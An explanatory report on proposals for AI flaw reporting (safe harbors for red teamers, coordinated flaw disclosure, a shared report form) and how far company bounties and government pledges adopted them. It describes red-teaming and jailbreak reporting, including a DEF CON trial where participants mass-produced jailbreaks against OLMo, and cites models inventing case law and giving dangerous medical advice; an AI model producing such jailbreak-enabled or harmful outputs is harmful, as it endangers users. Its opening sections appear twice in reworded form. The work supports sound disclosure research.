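# How far AI flaw-reporting proposals were taken up in company policies and government frameworks

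## What the flaw-reporting proposals asked for

AI flaw reporting is the practice of telling an AI developer, and others who need to know, that a model behaves in an unsafe, insecure or otherwise unwanted way. Anyone may notice such behaviour, including security specialists, academics and patients asking about a drug dose. Most of the recent debate concerns general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which accept almost any request and are built into other firms' services. Developers test these models before release, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI*, a paper on a common reporting form, that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when customers use a system in ways nobody considered during development.

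Software companies developed a routine for handling flaw reports decades ago. In 2024 and 2025, overlapping groups of researchers proposed adapting it to AI, with protection for people who test models and a way to send each report to every company it concerns. Company policies, voluntary pledges, public databases and government rules could all have put these ideas into practice.

### How software companies handle reported weaknesses

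In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), someone who finds a security weakness reports it privately, the vendor gets time to fix it, and then the finding becomes public. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) has coordinated such disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

A shorter companion page, CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides the process into six phases. For example, a researcher might find that a specially built file crashes a library for unpacking compressed files (discovery) and send the library's maker instructions for reproducing the crash (reporting). The maker's analysts confirm the crash and rank it against everything else in their queue (validation and prioritization), then write and test a patch (remediation). The researcher and the maker publish a notice (public awareness), and the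 firms that run the library install the patch (deployment). According to CERT/CC, the participants keep asking throughout what they should do and who else needs to know, and they stop when there is nothing left to do and nobody else to tell.

Flaws are kept secret between the report and publication because publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers more than users. The secrecy has to end at some point, or a vendor could bury a report by ignoring it. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may publish a flaw as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact an unresponsive vendor, even if there is no patch.

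If thirty manufacturers ship the faulty library inside their own products, the researcher has little chance of finding them all. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC or CISA, then takes the report, contacts the manufacturers and tries to hold them to a common publication date. But CERT/CC warns that each added party and each added week makes a leak more likely.

Companies that want reports publish a vulnerability disclosure program, which provides a channel for reports and sets rules for the people who send them. The rules include a scope, which lists the systems and types of problem the company accepts reports about. Many also include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. A program that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. In July 2026, US, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies described a mature disclosure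 program in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They recommend that suppliers accept reporters regardless of nationality or age, consider anonymous reports, reply within a set period such as two to three business days, and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research. The guide deals only with security, and defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit.

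### Where AI models strain the routine

A crafted file that crashes an unpacking library does so every time, but a language model may answer a question safely forty-nine times and dangerously on the fiftieth, and its makers expect some such errors. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter. One missed message gives the vendor almost no information, and even thousands may lead only to an updated training set, but an easy method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs, by contrast, are so bad that a single one is enough to report. A useful report therefore needs to measure how often the behaviour occurs and on which inputs, and somebody has to judge whether that rate is acceptable.

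Flaws are also harder to reproduce, because a company can change a model it hosts without showing users a version number, and nobody outside the company can then check the old behaviour. Fixing a flaw may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose.

Many AI failures also have no attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) cites two cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, in which lawyers filed court briefs citing case law that a language model had made up. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, though nobody had exploited anything. The definition used by Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public catalogue of software weaknesses, requires an exploitable weakness with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, so invented precedents fit it badly.

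A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, often works on several developers' models. Software products share weaknesses too, as the thirty manufacturers show, so the difference is one of degree. But a manufacturer can search its products for a particular library, while two separately trained models can fail in the same way without a shared component to search for. The second developer may learn of the problem only if someone tells it.

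### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

The FLARE-AI paper's table of definitions draws on this whole line of work. A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. It is the broadest term and applies even where there is no malice and no harm has yet occurred. An *incident* is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers call a set of conditions that may lead to an incident a *hazard*, and security professionals call it a *vulnerability*.

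CERT/CC defines a software vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The AI definition of "flaw" borrows this wording but extends it beyond security policies. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw slightly differently, as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of a model's design, so what counts as a flaw depends on what the developer has written down.

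Two invented examples make the difference between instruments easier to see.

- *Flaw A* is a jailbreak that works on the models of several companies. A researcher has found it, and nobody has yet used it to cause harm.
- *Flaw B* is a chatbot's habit of giving ordinary users dangerous medical advice. It happens often, and no attacker is involved.

The form that Longpre and colleagues designed for FLARE-AI opens by asking, among other things, whether a flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Flaw A has not caused harm but could be used with bad intent, which makes it a vulnerability. Flaw B could not be used that way. It is a hazard until a user follows the advice and is hurt. Each such injury is an incident, and the flaw itself persists. Somebody used to software bug reports would recognise flaw A fairly easily, but flaw B is a harder test of any reporting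 channel.

### The call for a safe harbor

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 5, 2024) begins with an obstacle researchers face before they can report a flaw. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation, or sue. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who had shown that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem" lost access repeatedly, at a cost of hundreds of dollars.

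The evidence is limited because it comes largely from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who concede that this leaves out everyone the terms deterred from starting research. The argument about contract terms does not depend on those anecdotes. Several companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized account access, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

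The paper contains draft text for two commitments. In the legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue anyone whose good-faith research complies with its disclosure policy. It treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and waives any conflicting terms of use. It also gives up claims under US copyright law for getting around technical protections. In the technical safe harbor, the company promises reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, an independently reviewed access program, an appeals process and reinstatement of accounts penalised by mistake. Both would cover testing for any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would respect privacy, report promptly and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

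One worry is that bad actors would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, which a court could examine afterwards, and that anyone who used a jailbreak to do harm would already have broken the rules. This answer seems sound for lawsuits but is weaker for decisions about blocking accounts, which a company has to make within minutes or hours. They acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers beforehand, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals.

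## What the flaw-reporting proposals asked for

AI flaw reporting is the practice of telling an AI developer, and others who need to know, that a model behaves in an unsafe, insecure or otherwise unwanted way. Anyone may notice such behaviour, including security specialists, academics and patients asking about a drug dose. Most of the recent debate concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which accept almost any request and can be built into other firms' services. Developers test these models before release, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a paper on a common reporting form, argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when customers use a system in ways that nobody considered during development.

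Software companies faced the same problem decades earlier and developed a routine for handling it. In 2024 and 2025, overlapping groups of researchers proposed adapting that routine to AI, with protection for people who test models and a way to send a report to every company it concerns. Company policies, voluntary pledges, public databases and government rules could all have put these proposals into practice. Judging how far they did requires knowing exactly what the researchers asked for, and those requests are hard to understand without knowing the software routine.

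### How software companies handle reported weaknesses

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), someone who finds a security weakness reports it privately, the vendor gets time to fix it, and then the finding becomes public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

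A shorter companion page, CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides the process into six phases. For example, a researcher might find that a specially built file crashes a library for unpacking compressed files (discovery). She writes up how to reproduce the crash and sends this to the library's maker (reporting). The maker's analysts confirm the crash and rank it against everything else in their queue (validation and prioritization), then write and test a patch (remediation). She and the maker publish a notice (public awareness), and the firms that run the library install the patch (deployment). According to CERT/CC, the participants keep asking throughout what they should do and who else needs to know, and they stop when there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

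Reported flaws are kept secret for a time because publishing a weakness before it is fixed can help attackers more than users. The secrecy has to end, though, or a vendor could bury a report by ignoring it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* says the agency may publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to reach an unresponsive vendor, even if there is no patch.

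If thirty manufacturers ship the faulty library in their products, the researcher is unlikely to find them all. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC or CISA, then takes the report, contacts the manufacturers and tries to hold them to a common publication date. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties are involved and the flaw is kept secret for longer.

Companies that want reports publish a vulnerability disclosure program, which consists of a channel for receiving reports and rules for the people who send them. The rules set a scope, which lists the systems and types of problem that the company accepts reports about. Many also contain a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. A program that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. In July 2026, US, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies described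 mature disclosure programs in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They recommend that suppliers let people take part regardless of nationality or age, consider anonymous reports, reply within a set period such as two to three business days, and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research. The whole guide is about security, and it defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit.

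### Where AI models strain the routine

A crafted file that crashes an unpacking library will do so every time, but a language model may answer a question safely forty-nine times and dangerously on the fiftieth, and its makers expect some such errors. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses a spam filter to illustrate the difficulty this creates for reporting. One missed message gives the vendor almost no information, and even thousands may add little, but an easy method for getting messages past the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs are so bad that a single one is enough to justify a report. A useful report therefore needs a measure of how often the behaviour occurs and over which inputs, and somebody has to judge whether that rate is acceptable.

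AI flaws are also harder to reproduce. A company can change a model it hosts without showing users a version number, and after a fix, nobody outside the company can check the old behaviour. Fixing a flaw may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose.

Many AI failures also have no attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) points to two cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, in which lawyers filed court briefs citing case law that a language model had made up. Nobody exploited a weakness, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed. Such cases fit badly in the main public catalogue of software weaknesses, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), whose definition requires an exploitable weakness with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability.

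A single flaw can also affect several companies, as when a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, works on several developers' models. Software has shared weaknesses too, as the case of the thirty manufacturers shows, so this difference from software is one of degree. But a manufacturer can search its products for a particular library, while two separately trained models can fail in the same way with no common component to search for. The second developer may learn of the problem only if someone tells it.

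### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

The FLARE-AI paper has a table of definitions that draws on this whole line of work. A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. It is the broadest term, and it applies even if there is no malice and no harm has occurred yet. An *incident* is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second.

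CERT/CC defines a software vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The AI definition of "flaw" adapts this wording to cover more than security policies. Cattell and colleagues use "flaw" slightly differently, to mean unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of a model's design, which ties a flaw to what the developer has written down.

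Two invented examples make the differences between reporting channels easier to see.

- *Flaw A* is a jailbreak that works on the models of several companies. A researcher has found it, and nobody has yet used it to cause harm.
- *Flaw B* is a chatbot's habit of giving ordinary users dangerous medical advice. It happens often, and no attacker is involved.

The form Longpre and colleagues designed for FLARE-AI opens with questions that include whether a flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Flaw A has not caused harm but could be used with bad intent, so it is a vulnerability. Flaw B could not be used that way. It is a hazard until a user follows the advice and comes to harm. Each such injury is an incident, and the flaw itself persists. Somebody used to software bug reports would recognise flaw A without much trouble, so flaw B is the harder test of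 any reporting channel.

### The call for a safe harbor

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 5, 2024) begins with an obstacle researchers face before they can report a flaw. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of that work. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation, or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. An artist who found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator repeatedly lost access, along with hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees.

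The evidence of a chilling effect is thin because it comes largely from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who concede that this leaves out everyone the terms deterred from starting. The contractual part of the argument rests on the companies' policies, which were public. Several companies already had safe harbors, but these covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized account access, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

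The proposal included two draft commitments for companies to adopt. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone whose good-faith research complies with its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, give up claims under US copyright law for getting around technical protections, and waive any conflicting terms of use. Under the technical safe harbor, it would promise reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, along with an independently reviewed access program, an appeals process and reinstatement after mistakes. Both would cover behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, not only security issues. In return, researchers would respect privacy, report promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

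Bad actors could call themselves researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, which a court could examine afterwards, and that anyone who used a jailbreak to do harm would already have broken the rules. This is a good answer for lawsuits but a weaker one for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to block someone long before any court looks at the matter. They acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers beforehand, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals. A company's promise also cannot bind a prosecutor. Producing certain images is a crime in some jurisdictions whatever the purpose, and Longpre and colleagues look to governments to address that.

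### Judging a model against its own documentation

A safe harbor protects people who report flaws but does not settle what happens to their reports. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee addressed that question in the same year. Their proposal starts with the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model. The card would state the *intent* of the whole system, with measurable claims where possible, and its *scope*, including known problems that the developer does not expect to fix within a year. The proposal defines a flaw as a departure from the card.

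The reporter submits sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an argument that the outputs contradict the card. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the stated intent and scope. It may ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because the reporter picked unrepresentative samples. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine data the vendor considers too sensitive to show the reporter. Accepted cases stay on file with their samples so the vendor can rerun them on later versions of the model.

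Tying flaws to documentation gives both sides a definite standard to argue over, but it also lets the developer set that standard. A developer that lists unreliable medical answers as a known limitation could reject flaw B as out of scope. Cattell and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a "common use" clause that brings a purpose into scope once enough people use a model for it, even if the developer never intended that use. If many users ask a chatbot about their symptoms, flaw B becomes reportable again. The proposal leaves a placeholder for the threshold, which would be a percentage of users or a number of deployments.

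*To Err is AI*, by McGregor and colleagues, describes a trial of the idea in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo's model card made deliberately unachievable claims. The organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The system recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not show the judges only the failures.

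Most submissions were returned at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had shown one instance of a known kind of failure, typically a single successful jailbreak, without evidence that the model failed systematically. The judges introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts alongside the $500 award for systematic failures, but they received a flood of jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce and stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges refused his single prompts, and again when they stopped accepting jailbreaks for the small award, but the $50 payments in between kept him going. After several discussions with the judges, he built systematic demonstrations and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues conclude that vendors should seek reports of systematic violations while still giving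 some recognition to proofs of concept.

The trial shows that people trained on software bugs can learn to report statistical flaws, at least with judges in the same room. The organizers doubt that the event would have worked without that face-to-face help. The trial did not test the independent appeals panel that Cattell and colleagues had wanted, because the judges came from the vendor and its safety partners.

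### The proposal of March 2025

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors from 24 organizations, set out the broadest plan. Longpre and Appel, two of its authors, described its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a post for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. They describe researchers who find a flaw and either tell nobody or tell one developer and overlook the other companies it affects.

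The proposed remedy starts with a standard AI Flaw Report. It identifies the system, records the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policy the flaw violates, and includes tags that help the recipient set priorities. For flaws in a model's outputs, the reporter also measures how often the unwanted output appears for relevant prompts. For example, a report about dangerous medical advice would include the share of medical questions that drew a dangerous answer, such as 40 in 500, whereas a software bug report would include steps to trigger a crash.

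The post recommends that developers replace the bare email address with an interface that accepts anonymous reports and lets reporters follow their cases through to a fix. It also recommends extending bounties, which often cover only security, to safety and trustworthiness. Finally, it recommends a safe harbor under which developers take no legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the rules of engagement.

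The plan calls for a new AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive each report and pass it to everyone who can act on it: model developers, hosting services, app makers, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. The center would also set the delay and handle requests to extend it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which restates the proposal for a wider audience, describes a system in which recipients would subscribe to reports by tag. Meta would subscribe to "Llama 3.3", and an agency might subscribe to reports tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

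Without a center, the researcher who finds Flaw A tells the developer she knows best, and that developer fixes only its own model. Once she publishes, attackers have a working method against the other developers' models. With a center, she would file a single report, and all the developers would start work during the same period of secrecy. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues found that the finder of such a flaw still had to notify each company herself. They also note that a central store of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for attackers. The Stanford post does not settle who would run the center, who would pay for it, or what would oblige a company to act on the reports it received.

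### Five elements and three grades

Taken together, the proposals come down to five elements. Any policy, pledge, database or law can have some of them and lack others.

| Element | What the proposals asked for | What a narrower version looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Standard report | One form with the same fields, usable by any reporter and any recipient | A shared form that recipients may ignore |
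| Scope beyond security | Safety and other unwanted behaviour count, with or without an attacker | Security problems plus a short list of safety topics |
| Open channel | Anyone may report, without a contract or an invitation | A channel for vetted or invited researchers |
| Protection for good-faith researchers | No lawsuits and no account penalties for those who follow the rules | Protection for security research only, or at the company's sole discretion |
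| Routing | The report reaches the other parties that the flaw affects | The recipient may pass the report on but need not |

An instrument has *adopted* an element when it includes the substance of it, under any name. It has *diluted* the element when its version is narrowed, optional or limited to some reporters, as in the table's last column. The element is *absent* when the instrument includes no version of it. These grades measure how closely an instrument follows the proposals, not how good it is. A company may have sound reasons for a narrow scope. For example, 200 reports kept a panel of volunteers and specialists busy for two days, and a popular chatbot has far more than 495 users.

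The two example flaws depend on different rows. Flaw B depends on scope, because a channel limited to exploitable weaknesses excludes it however good the form is. Flaw A can often be reported through some channel, but the report then stops at one company.

### Why a match does not prove influence

A company or government that has adopted an element may not have taken it from these papers, since much of the content is older. The protective wording that CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* recommends to US agencies comes partly from a 2016 government working group. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 slide deck from CERT/CC's parent, the Software Engineering Institute, discussed what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research,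 and leading AI companies made pledges on outside reporting at the White House in 2023.

Researchers also took ideas from companies. Cattell and colleagues cite the scope documents of Google's and Microsoft's AI bounties as good examples, and the 2025 paper lists both firms among its affiliations. Longpre and Appel say their report form draws on work already under way at the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database and MITRE, the nonprofit that manages the CVE catalogue.

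A footnote in the safe harbor paper documents one case of direct influence. According to it, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its own safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the scope of the protected activities remained somewhat ambiguous. This is the proposers' account, but there is less evidence of influence for most of the later matches. OpenAI made the change before the paper came out, so comparing publication dates alone would have ruled out the one documented case of influence.

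## Voluntary pledges on outside reporting and how they were kept

In July 2023, before the safe harbor paper came out, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to report problems in their models. Eight more made the same promise that September. Companies also made promises to the British government and at an international summit in Seoul, and the G7 governments included outside reporting in a code of conduct. None of these pledges carried a penalty for breaking them, so their value depends on exactly what the companies promised and whether checks found that they had kept their promises.

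### What companies promised the White House

The pledge to encourage outside reporting of AI flaws is the fourth of eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

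The signatories acknowledged that a model may still have weaknesses after thorough red-teaming. Each promised either to establish "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to encourage people to responsibly disclose weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviour, or to include its AI systems in its existing bug bounty program.

The pledge mentions unsafe behaviour only in connection with new bounties. A company that extends an existing bounty can keep its old rules, which it probably wrote for security bugs. For example, a company that starts paying for bugs that let one user read another user's chats has included an AI system in its program and kept its promise. It can still reject flaw B, the dangerous medical advice, because there is no attacker, and flaw A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, if its rules exclude jailbreaks.

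The promise also applied only to some models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the wording of the two 2023 rounds. The July version covered models more powerful overall than any already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. Read literally, neither version covered the products in use when the companies signed. This mattered less as companies replaced those products with stronger models.

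The commitment lacks most of what researchers later proposed. It has no report form, no time limit for a reply and no protection for people who test models, and a company may choose who takes part in its bounty. The closest provision to routing is a separate commitment to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments about risks, including attempts to get around safeguards, a description that fits Flaw A. But a company can work toward sharing without ever sharing anything, and this second commitment does not mention reports from outsiders.

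The White House described the promise more generously to the public. According to its fact sheet for the September signatories, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities, and a "robust reporting mechanism" would allow quick fixes. Because a reporting mechanism need not be a bounty, a company with a well-run public inbox but no prize money fits the fact sheet and breaks the commitment. An invitation-only bounty keeps the commitment, but if it is the company's only channel, nobody else has anywhere to send a report. Later checks found both problems.

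### The British, G7 and Seoul versions

The British government collected its own set of pledges around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Each company wrote its own pledge, so there is no common text, but the government said it wanted clear, public and user-friendly processes for reporting "model vulnerabilities", based on those software companies already use, and it stressed that these processes must work in practice. Model vulnerabilities included jailbreaks and data poisoning, but also bias and general performance problems. In its passage on product security, the government also asked for a legal safe harbour for researchers who report vulnerabilities, and for companies to share problems with the wider community.

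The British description is noticeably closer than the American text to what researchers went on to propose.

| Element | White House commitments, 2023 | British government's description, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard report | Absent | Absent |
| Scope beyond security | Diluted: a new bounty should cover unsafe behaviour, but a company may extend a security bounty instead | Adopted: bias and performance problems count |
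| Open channel | Diluted: an invitation-only bounty is enough | Adopted: a public process |
| Protection for good-faith researchers | Absent | Diluted: legal protection for security research |
| Routing | Diluted: a separate promise to work toward sharing | Diluted: companies pass problems on, by no set route |

The grades in the right-hand column apply to what the government wanted. Since companies drafted their own promises, any of them could offer less.

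The G7 published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct in October 2023. Its 11 commitments cover subjects including risk management, data protection and transparency reporting. Wang and colleagues note that companies did not sign the Code as they did some national pledges, so it is hard to say that any particular company has broken it.

Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, which extended the pledge to companies in the United Arab Emirates, France, South Korea and China. Seven White House signatories, including Apple and Adobe, were not among the 16. Outside reporting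 was a minor part of the Seoul commitments. The main new promise was for each company to write a policy on how it assesses risks and at what point it would act to reduce them.

### Sending test reports to the companies

In February 2024 an independent researcher, acting in a personal capacity, tested the reporting channels of companies that had made the American and British promises. The researcher read each company's published process for ordinary security bugs and for model flaws, then sent test reports. The test used the broad British idea of a model vulnerability.

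The results were poor. A company that only listed a contact email address and answered its messages would have earned 17 points, enough to place in the top five. Google and Nvidia earned perfect scores. Google paid bounties for model flaws, and Nvidia had an unusually clear and easy-to-use contact point for reporting them.

Companies did much better on security bugs than on model flaws, and those that handled both through one process did better than those that kept them separate. The researcher suggested that companies have had more practice with security processes or take them more seriously. Difficulty is not a convincing excuse, because the researcher could find a press contact for every one of these companies within minutes, and it was always a plain email address.

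A reply to a test message shows that somebody reads the inbox, but a single round of messages cannot show whether the company would investigate and fix a real flaw. The test also came only five months after the September group had signed. It is still useful because the researcher contacted the companies instead of relying on their descriptions of themselves.

### Scoring the 16 White House signatories

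Wang and colleagues, by contrast, contacted nobody and judged each company on what it had published by December 31, 2024. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each one, for a total of 480 scores. Two of them scored every item independently and agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. A zero means that they found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company did nothing.

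Companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%). Wang and colleagues give the 53.3% average in their results section, but their abstract gives 52% on the publisher's page and 53% or 54% in other versions.

Outside reporting had two indicators, each worth one point. The first was for establishing a bounty, contest or prize that rewarded outsiders for disclosing model vulnerabilities and safety issues. The scheme had to cover the company's flagship model or AI system, with enough public information to show how it worked and how to join. A company-wide bounty did not count toward this point. The second was for expanding an existing bug bounty to AI systems, for instance by adding parts of the flagship model or new categories of vulnerability.

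| Points | Companies | Evidence that Wang and colleagues accepted or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | A bounty for AI, and AI within an existing program |
| 1 of 2 | Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta | AI within an existing program only |
| 1 of 2 | Inflection | A closed pilot bounty; it had no earlier program to extend |
| 0 of 2 | Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No bounty that clearly covered AI models, or too little information about one |

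The total is 11 out of a possible 32 points, an average of 34.4%. Wang and colleagues single out only one commitment as weaker, the one on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model).

The average somewhat understates how well the companies kept their promise, because the rubric scores two alternatives as separate requirements. The commitment lets a company either set up a new bounty or add AI to an existing one. The rubric has a point for each, so a company that fully carried out one option scores 50%. Google lost a point for not setting up new bounties, though it had expanded its existing program to cover attacks specific to generative AI, as the commitment allows. If either option were enough, eight of the 16 companies would pass.

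The scoring was lenient in other respects. Anthropic's bounty for model safety issues earned full marks even though it was open by invitation only, and Inflection earned its point with a closed pilot. Cohere also ran an invitation-only bounty, but scored zero because it had published too little about it. Under the five elements, an invitation-only bounty is a diluted channel, since a patient who noticed flaw B, for example, could not have reported it through Anthropic's program.

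Some companies scored zero on reporting despite having schemes that sounded relevant. Apple had extended its bug bounty to the cloud system that runs its AI features, but not to the AI itself. Scale AI had offered prizes for very hard exam questions, but the project was not meant to get people to disclose unsafe behaviour. Cohere let people stress-test and deliberately attack its models, which is important to researchers worried about losing their accounts. That permission helped Cohere earn a point under safety research but did not raise its reporting score.

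Wang and colleagues gave Nvidia a zero because they found no bounty, contest or prize, although the researcher who sent test reports in February 2024 had given it a perfect score. Nvidia had a working inbox, as the researchers' proposals recommended, but had not set up the paid scheme it promised the White House. Anthropic kept that promise with an invitation-only program, but the program did not open a reporting channel to everyone. If a government has to choose between the two, an open inbox probably matters more, because few people who notice a flaw like B are looking for a reward and many would never qualify for an invitation.

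### Did the pledge change anything?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, earned nine of their 12 possible points for outside reporting, while the other ten companies earned two of 20. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, earning ten of 14 points compared with one of 16, which was Adobe's.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories scored higher because their business already suited the commitments. They doubt that extra time explains the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. If they are right, much of the score reflects what large software companies do anyway. Meta earned its point for an existing bounty on privacy and security issues that included its language models. Adobe already had a bounty that it could extend to Firefly, its image generator.

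There are signs that the pledge had some effect. Google announced the expansion of its rewards to generative AI in a 2023 post titled "Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI", and Microsoft described its new AI bounty in an update it prepared for the Bletchley summit. But a company can present something it had already planned as a promise kept. Nobody recorded what each company was doing before it signed, so the scores cannot be used to tell whether the pledge changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges include a public report from each company after six months, partly to show whether it did anything it would not have done otherwise.

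### The complaint about narrow bounties

A year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported a complaint from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies for the project AI Lab Watch. He thought the commitment was worded so vaguely that even a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". He said the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, technically met the commitment but left out jailbreaks and cases where a model helps someone do harm.

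That description follows from the option of extending an existing program. The companies could reject flaw A outright, even though it is the sort of weakness red teams look for. Flaw B would not have fit Meta's program either, because it covered privacy and security.

Refusing to pay for jailbreaks is a sensible way to avoid the flood of submissions that judges faced at the DEF CON trial, but refusing to accept them at all is harder to defend. A company could have kept its bounty narrow and accepted everything else through an unpaid form, but the White House commitment covers only payment and did not require such a form.

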